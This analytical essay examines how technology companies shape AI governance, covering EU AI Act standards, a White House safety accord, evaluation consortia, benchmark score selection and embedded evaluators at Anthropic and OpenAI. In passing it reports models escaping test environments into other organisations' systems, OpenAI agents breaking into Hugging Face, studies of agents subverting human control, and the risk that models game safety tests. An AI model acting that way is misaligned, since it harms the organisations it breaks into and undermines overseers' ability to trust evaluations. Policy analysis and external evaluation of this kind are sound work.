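For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had introduced documentation, extra steps before a product's release and reusable technical tools, but these often failed to change the product. They had no authority over product teams and found it hard to win arguments about harms that had not happened yet. They did better when they could point to a possible regulation or show that a problem made the product worse. As a result,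 their work left out most concerns that were neither a legal risk nor a quality problem.

This only partly supports Edelman, because the law also gave the ethics staff one of their best arguments, so a binding standard could make their work less symbolic. The researchers heard only from people who worked on ethics, and a product manager might have remembered the same disputes differently.

The interviews predate most of the current rules, and some of the newer evidence comes from accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents, and all three companies had published safety policies. But a control can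 fail without having existed only for show, and the companies disclosed these failures themselves.

### The Commission's power to refuse

Official recognition lets a public body reject a whole standard. The Commission made use of this well before any AI Act standard was finished. In February 2025, its officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist they would use for the final assessment, so the experts writing them learned what would fail while they could still change it. When the Commission relied on outside consultants for assessments, it often had to reject standards or send them back because nobody had caught the faults earlier. For the AI Act, it decided to use its own staff instead.

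The European Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that fits the law and follows the proper procedure. Technical and legal questions are hard to separate, though. For example, whether a standard on bias needs a pass mark could be either.

If the standards are inadequate or never arrive, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which bring the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This gives companies a reason to prefer a standard that the Commission will accept over no standard.

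In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider only if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. That weakens the threat of common specifications. The Commission would also need experts to write them, and many of the obvious candidates are already in JTC 21.

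### Sixteen more months

The Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that received the Council's final approval in June 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gave the small AI Office the added responsibility of enforcement when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model.

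In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed a letter calling for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for one on the high-risk rules in September. A Commission spokesperson responded to the companies' letter by ruling out any pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

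The late standards may explain the postponement as well as the companies' letters do. Gardhouse and colleagues call them a key factor in the delay. The first AI Act standard received its citation about ten weeks after the duties were originally due to start. Had the duties started on time, no provider would have had a harmonised standard to follow, so legislators might well have postponed them even if no company had written. The companies may have had more effect on the length of the delay, although they got less than the two years they wanted.

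Most of the remaining standards will probably miss CEN-CENELEC's target of late 2026, and providers may well ask for more time again. An expert who delays a draft for a year, for good reasons or bad, can help postpone a legal duty without asking for more time.

Whether a delay does more harm than weaker wording depends on how long the wording stays in force. Suppose a good standard would prevent 300 of the hiring tool's 400 wrongful rejections each year. Starting it 16 months late allows 400 rejections that it would have prevented (300 × 16/12). If the standard instead starts on time but has weaker wording that prevents only 200 a year, it allows an extra 100 rejections each year. After four years, the weaker wording has done as much harm as the delay, and after that it does more.

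A delay can also have permanent effects, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems.

### The companies that signed the code

The duties for general-purpose models started on time, in August 2025. By about mid-2026, 24 providers had signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

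If the drafters softened the code to win signatures, they did not persuade Meta, which still has to obey the Act. But the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so for the first year Meta probably risked little by refusing to sign except criticism and more questions from the AI Office. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

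Companies that sign the code still have many choices in how they apply it. For AI agents, the code lists safeguards such as ways to identify an agent or monitor incidents, but it requires no particular one and lets the provider judge which are suitable. A signatory acting in good faith can also submit its Model Report up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full assessment of its risks.

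### The White House Accord

Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Accord is two pages long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

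The Accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

At first there were no deadlines. On 3 December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

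| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". This wording suggests that the companies will write the standards themselves, perhaps with help from their joint meetings. The published deadlines don't include a step for a public body to approve the standards.

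The order of the deadlines is odd. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and its board may review compliance on the day the standards are due. The auditor could usefully spend that month criticising the company's drafts, but if it helped write them, it would later be checking its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of this kind of conflict. The Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by asking for either a thorough examination of all its controls or a quick look at a few. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do this work, but the gap is real. The Accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Some of the companies already let outside evaluators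 work inside their laboratories, and may do more than the Accord requires.

The Accord is a poor test of whether implementation matters most, because the same six companies agreed on its scope, will probably write the standards, and will choose the auditors. It also isn't clear that their involvement weakened the rules. Without them, an administration that wanted AI companies to police themselves might have produced no rules at all. If Congress later turns the Accord into law, company practice could become the legal test, much as Edelman described.

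### Do Not Track

A specification can fail even when the technology works. Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a signal, "DNT: 1", meaning that the user did not want to be tracked. Firefox introduced it in 2011, after staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed the idea, and the other main browsers followed. A website that received the signal could keep tracking the user, because no American law required it to stop.

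In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, set up a working group on Do Not Track, a browser signal that a user does not want to be tracked. The group included browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates, who could not agree on what a website had to do when it received the signal. Advertisers were more willing to stop targeting ads than to stop collecting data, while privacy advocates wanted much of the collection to end. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default was not the user's choice, and Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser.

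The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, left the W3C's Do Not Track working group in 2013, as did Jonathan Mayer, who had helped develop the signal. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few websites and other services had adopted the specification. Apple then removed the setting from Safari because websites could use the signal to help identify people.

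Strictly speaking, company influence on Do Not Track came during drafting, which never ended because the W3C never adopted a final standard. The dispute over what counted as compliance also belongs to drafting, since websites could hardly comply with a request that nobody had defined. The case at first looks like a clear one of influence during implementation because users chose the setting, browsers sent the signal and most websites ignored it. Congress could have made the signal binding before the working group first met, which would have been an agenda-setting decision.

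Global Privacy Control, a later signal launched in 2020, fared differently. It works in almost the same way but makes a narrower request, that a website not sell or share the user's data. California had passed a law in 2018 that let residents refuse such sales, and its regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a refusal. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state accusations that included ignoring the signal.

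Comparing the two signals cannot isolate one cause, because the newer one had a clearer meaning and was also backed by a law and a willing enforcer. But websites could always read the older signal, so technical difficulty cannot explain why so many ignored it.

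## Evaluation consortia and company-backed tests

Regulators could check whether Sephora's website obeyed a privacy signal simply by sending it one. Checking whether an AI model would help a user plan a cyberattack is harder, because somebody first has to invent a test. AI companies supply much of the money, expertise and model access this work needs.

Companies give input on AI safety tests through evaluation consortia and contracts. Consortia produce shared tests, and often scores, rather than a text to vote on. Under a contract, one company lets one tester examine its models on terms they have agreed. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes such work since GPT-4, in which outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of a model. If a company leaves a consortium, the other members can carry on, but if it ends a contract, the testing stops.

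### Who decides in three testing bodies

NIST launched a consortium around its new AI Safety Institute in February 2024. More than 200 organisations joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, universities and civil society groups. NIST led the consortium and chose its topics, including capability tests and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). Members signed a research agreement and contributed expertise. The institute had only about a dozen staff and $10 million for 2024 and 2025, according to Araujo and colleagues, so it probably relied heavily on members for technical detail.

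The government kept control of the agenda and changed it in 2025. Will Knight reported in *Wired* that March that NIST had sent members a new agreement. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted, and it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on detecting discrimination by race, gender or age. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some companies may have welcomed these changes, but they came after a new president took office, and nobody has shown that companies asked for them.

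MLCommons gives its members more control. It is a non-profit whose members are mostly technology companies and universities, and it was known for tests of computing speed before it began working on AI safety. The first chairs of its safety working group were Peter Mattson of Google, Percy Liang of Stanford and Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology. Early participants included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests.

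AILuminate covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice. It doesn't test whether a model discriminates when it makes decisions, so a chatbot that ranked disabled applicants unfairly could still get a high grade. Its first version had about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons kept half secret so developers could not train their models on them. Other AI models judged the answers.

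Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons used two small open models as a reference and graded a system "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers was between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 4% of prompts, a chatbot that does so for 5% is "Good", one at 1% is "Very Good", and one at 13% is "Poor" because it exceeds three times the reference rate. The top grade, "Excellent", is the only one with a fixed threshold, which is 0.1%. A company that persuaded the working group to pick a less safe reference could improve its grade without changing its chatbot.

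There is no evidence that any company did this. In the first results, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft received "Very Good" grades, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model received "Good", and no model received "Excellent". The only "Poor" grade went to a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

Only companies that develop frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum, so it is an industry body rather than a full consortium. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It mostly publishes advice on how to test models and leaves the testing to its members.

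| | NIST consortium | MLCommons, for AILuminate | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies, universities, public bodies, civil society | Mostly companies and universities | Frontier AI developers |
| Leadership | NIST | Working-group chairs, at first from Google and two universities | Executive director and a board from member companies |
| Who chooses the hazards | NIST | Working group | Member companies |
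| Who writes the tests | NIST, with members' experts | Working group, with outside suppliers | Each company, with shared advice |
| Who decides what to publish | NIST | MLCommons | The Forum for its advice, each company for its results |

Companies therefore have the least formal control in the NIST consortium and the most in the Forum. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were planning a standards authority that would have similar founders to the Forum but would also set requirements.

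### How tests turn into guidance

A list of hazards can come into use before the test it was written for. In April 2024, months before AILuminate was finished, Meta released Llama Guard 2, a filter for unsafe chatbot messages trained on categories based on the MLCommons list. Developers who installed the filter also adopted much of the working group's view of what counts as unsafe. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, worked with MLCommons on a Chinese version of AILuminate.

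In 2025 NIST began trying to shape formal standards more directly by writing "zero drafts", early texts based on public input that it would offer to private standards bodies as a starting point. Testing was one of the first subjects. Supplying the starting text gives a public agency the advantage that companies gained in JTC 21 by submitting their internal policies as first drafts, although a committee can still rewrite it.

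The Forum's advice could have an official effect even without such a handover, because a report that most leading developers endorse would be useful evidence of the "state of the art" under the EU code of practice.

### Paying for a test, and choosing which scores to show

OpenAI was involved in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, before the test existed. The research organisation Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the test's development.

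OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems.

Epoch also arranged to keep the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, which gives outsiders a way to check the promise. Suppose a model solves 60 of the 250 other problems, or 24%. If it has not seen the solutions, it should also solve about 12 of the 50. If it solved only two, cheating would be a more likely explanation than bad luck. (The held-out problems have to be about as hard as the others for this to work.)

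The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch used a larger set of problems than OpenAI had, and OpenAI had tested a more powerful version of the model, so the result does not prove cheating. Epoch has since withheld from OpenAI the solutions to some harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. It reported that GPT-5.2 Pro did better on these than on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. OpenAI's money clearly affected which test existed and who could see it, but the evidence that it inflated OpenAI's scores is weak.

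Chatbot Arena had a different weakness, because a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. On this website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined about two million of these comparisons and described the private testing. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

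Even if all 27 versions were equally good, some would get luckier votes than others. If luck alone gives the scores a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores will on average be above the true value by

E[max of n] ≈ 2.0σ for n = 27

If σ, the standard deviation of the chance variation in each version's score, is 10 points, Meta could expect to gain about 20 points by choosing the highest-scoring version. The versions were not identical, so part of any advantage would reflect a better model, and the part due to luck should shrink as people keep voting after release.

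Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a small model's training data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 205 models that the operators had stopped showing without announcing it, compared with the 47 officially listed as retired.

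The Arena's operators replied that its rules on private testing had been public since 2024, that any developer could submit more versions, and that a company that chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly. They also objected, fairly, that the training experiment used an AI judge instead of the Arena's voters. Their claim that any developer could submit more versions is less convincing, since a small laboratory may not be able to afford 27 versions. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, so they also had an interest in the results.

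Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, different from the one it released. The released version ranked far lower, and the operators tightened their rules. The Arena has since become a company, raised $100 million in 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers, including ones it ranks. The money can pay for a better test, but the company now has a reason to avoid displeasing its customers.

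### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. The agreements that followed are contracts, but an earlier exercise involving four companies was closer to a consortium. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

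The companies approved what METR disclosed about them, and each could have left quietly. That option could distort the results in the same way as private testing on Chatbot Arena. If a company with bad results had left, the report would have covered only the remaining companies, and readers might have thought the industry safer than it was.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving the promised access. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more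 limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

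| Stage | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: what to examine | Employee-like access | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor and, at least for Transluce, approves the staff |
| Drafting: how to examine it | METR designs its own assessments | METR sets priorities within one training run; Transluce can use some of its own tools |
| Implementation: access during the work | Internal tools and workspace | Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for extra access; Apollo needs it to interview staff who are not on an approved list |
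| Implementation: publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions and possible delays; further limits for Transluce and Apollo |

OpenAI's terms give it more influence over the agenda. METR can decide what to look for in the chosen training run, but a worrying sign in another run would fall outside the first assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But Transluce will publish what extra access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Most decisions to leave a subject out are never made public, and this clause would put some of them on record.

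Access to employees matters as well as access to models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who knew about a skipped test might mention it only there. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation.

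*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI also can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's part looked to him like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

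The strictest publication clause may be the one about unreleased models. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, which go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction matters because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release.

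### What the right to redact changed

Anthropic made extensive redactions to at least one assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is credible, but it could also justify redacting almost anything interesting about how a laboratory trains its models.

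METR still gave readers information they would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

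METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and none altered a conclusion. The veto could still have influenced the review if the reviewers left out something they expected Anthropic to block, but there is no sign that they did.

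Critics doubt that better clauses would be enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. METR's public disagreement in November suggests that it can criticise Anthropic, but doesn't address the objection that Anthropic can withdraw its authority. The White House Accord doesn't address this objection either, since it lets companies choose their own auditors.

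### Why testers need the companies

The best argument for company involvement is that outsiders can't test what they can't access. Until recently, external evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which evaluators can't learn by prompting the finished model.

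Company involvement can make tests more realistic, too. A developer knows what its users ask, what tools its agents have and how people try to get round its safeguards. An independent test written without this knowledge might measure the wrong thing. Companies can also pay for testing. Transluce has refused payment for its pilot but is letting OpenAI cover the computing costs, which a non-profit might find hard to meet.

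A company could provide a model and answer questions, much as an airline must let inspectors onto its aircraft, while a public body chose the hazards, set the pass marks and decided what readers may see. But no public body has a complete method ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled ways to measure whether advanced AI might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean that training has taught a model to game the tests. An auditor therefore has no fixed standard to check against and has to rely on judgement.

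This makes the redactions more harmful. If researchers agreed on a test and its pass mark, readers could learn a lot from a score alone. Because they don't, readers need to see the evidence to judge whether an evaluator's conclusion is sensible, and other researchers need it to develop a better test. Outsiders also can't repeat a test if the company has removed its details. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR agreement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

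Evaluators have started to write rules for their own work. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI hopes that its pilots will help establish best practices for the industry. If later agreements copy the clauses that OpenAI negotiated in 2026, those clauses could set the terms for evaluators who had no part in the negotiations.

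## Company funding and the choice of research questions

A research agenda is the set of questions that a researcher, a university or a whole field works on, and the priority each question gets. OpenAI agrees on a scope with each of its embedded evaluators before the work starts. University researchers can usually choose their own questions, but many need money, computing power or model access that companies control, so a company can change a research agenda without telling anyone what to study.

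Company funding can change which questions are studied without biasing the answers. Suppose a company pays for ten honest studies of whether its chatbot gives accurate medical advice, and for none on whether lonely users come to depend on it. All ten may reach the right answer, but nobody learns anything about dependence. Funding biases the answers when sponsored studies reach more favourable results than independent studies of the same question would. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* gives two likely causes of this bias, study designs that favour the product and sponsors who suppress unfavourable results. Peer reviewers can object to a bad design, but they have no chance to assess studies that were never run.

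### Money, computers, careers and example

A researcher who hopes for a second grant from a company has a reason to propose something the company will like. Companies also pay for conferences and help run them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked at the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. All but one, a workshop about banking, had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company.

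Researchers' computing power and access to models determine which studies they can do. Nur Ahmed, who measured industry's share of AI research for a 2023 paper in *Science*, said that many researchers had given up lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with companies (Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution* relays the interview). This can happen without any company intending it. Models that anyone can download have eased the problem, and they were the second most common kind of release in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But the developers of 80 of that year's 95 notable models did not release the training code, which makes it hard to study how training made a model unsafe.

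Job prospects can affect a student's choice of research topic years before any company provides funding. In 2024, 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 32% in academia, according to Stanford HAI. Some senior researchers hold posts in both. At the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry, the faculty has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that the institute has said little about ethical problems caused by its funders, though they accept that the funding may not be the reason.

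Companies also influence the choice of research questions through the research they publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 278 citations for each of OpenAI's papers on generative AI, compared with 22 for papers from six leading American universities. Researchers may cite a company's paper because they have taken up its question or because they used its software. Thousands cite the paper introducing PyTorch, Meta's programming library, after using the library to study questions of their own choosing.

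### What sponsors did in other fields

Alice Fabbri led a review of 36 studies of industry sponsorship and research agendas, most of them about health. In the nineteen that compared the topics different sponsors funded, companies favoured products and activities that could be sold. Seven used internal company documents, and ten asked researchers about their experience. Fabbri's university reported that the researchers' opinions of industry's role tended to match whether they accepted its money (University of Sydney, 2018).

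In one of Fabbri's own studies, 40% of the projects that food companies sponsored looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10% looked at highly processed food. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites this as evidence that companies can draw attention away from their products. The pattern is suggestive, but the percentages would mean much more if we knew how public funders divided their money between the two subjects.

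The evidence on tobacco is stronger because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files. The industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects and refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. One funded topic was whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable files from AI companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla, who compare these companies to the tobacco industry, say they cannot prove any intent to influence academics.

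Some studies of links between universities and companies found no significant skew in academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that research on both sides of this dispute relies on interviews, surveys and case studies, and that researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

Sponsors also influence work after the topic is settled. A 2006 overview of drug trials found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, rather than with a competitor's drug that might have worked better. Here, that counts as influence over drafting, because the company and the researchers had already agreed to study the drug. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, a 2025 review, also describes bias in both the agenda and the reporting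 of results. None of this work measures which of the two changes the evidence more.

### How large industry's share is

Ahmed's 2023 paper made industry's dominance of AI research widely known. It reported that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

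Companies directly fund a small share of AI papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% named a company as a funder, 51% named only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named no funder. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. The company figures are a minimum, since authors sometimes forget to mention a funder and may not count free computing time as funding.

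Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from large technology companies. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics, 19 had received such funding, 14 had not, and 16 gave too little information to tell. The figure usually quoted is 58%, which is 19 of the 33 whose funding could be determined. The share of all 49 would be 39% if none of the other 16 had received company money, and 71% if all of them had.

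Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. Companies therefore don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers for grants at these universities. They may have funded AI researchers in general, some of whom wrote about ethics. The study did not check whether funded professors chose different topics from unfunded ones.

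| What is counted | Year | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten AI conferences that acknowledge company funding | 2022 | 9% |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company author | 2020 | 38% |
| AI ethics professors at four universities who had ever received company funding | 2020 | 58% of those with known funding |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada taking industry jobs | 2024 | 63% |
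| Notable AI models | 2025 | 92% |

Critics of industry can cite the bottom row and defenders the top row, but neither figure is about safety research. The trend also does not always favour companies. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia.

### What safety researchers study

Strauss and colleagues come closest to comparing the safety research that companies and universities choose to do. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted these into eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper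 with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company safety research concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing, both of which mostly happen before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched every title and abstract for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use.

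The comparison looks different when it is broken down by subject.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
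| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies did much less work than universities on medicine and misinformation, though some of the medical gap may exist because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools. Companies gave twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy, which customers care about, and about the same share to persuasion and addiction. Universities also largely ignored several of these subjects, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

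The percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, so they do not mean that only 4% of company safety papers deal with real use. The keyword search would also miss a medical paper that wrote "doctors" instead of "clinicians". The sample begins almost three years before ChatGPT, when there was little public use to study. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2026, but its data still end in March 2025.

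They suggest several reasons for the gap. A company that publishes evidence of harm may help somebody sue it. Concern about AI causing human extinction has also shifted attention from the products built on AI models to the models themselves. Finally, outsiders cannot see the records of how people use these products. This last reason matters most for agenda-setting, because without those records universities cannot easily fill the gap, even with public money.

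Companies may also deal with a harm without publishing a research paper on it. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. *Brainrot* (2026) searched such documents from leading American and Chinese developers and found that discrimination and hate speech were a main safety concern throughout 2022–2025. Companies also keep some research private, sometimes for good reasons. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 papers from three companies into nine approaches to safety, and found that the companies had published nothing on two newer approaches that academics and civil society were exploring. It notes that a company might hold back safety research to avoid informing attackers.

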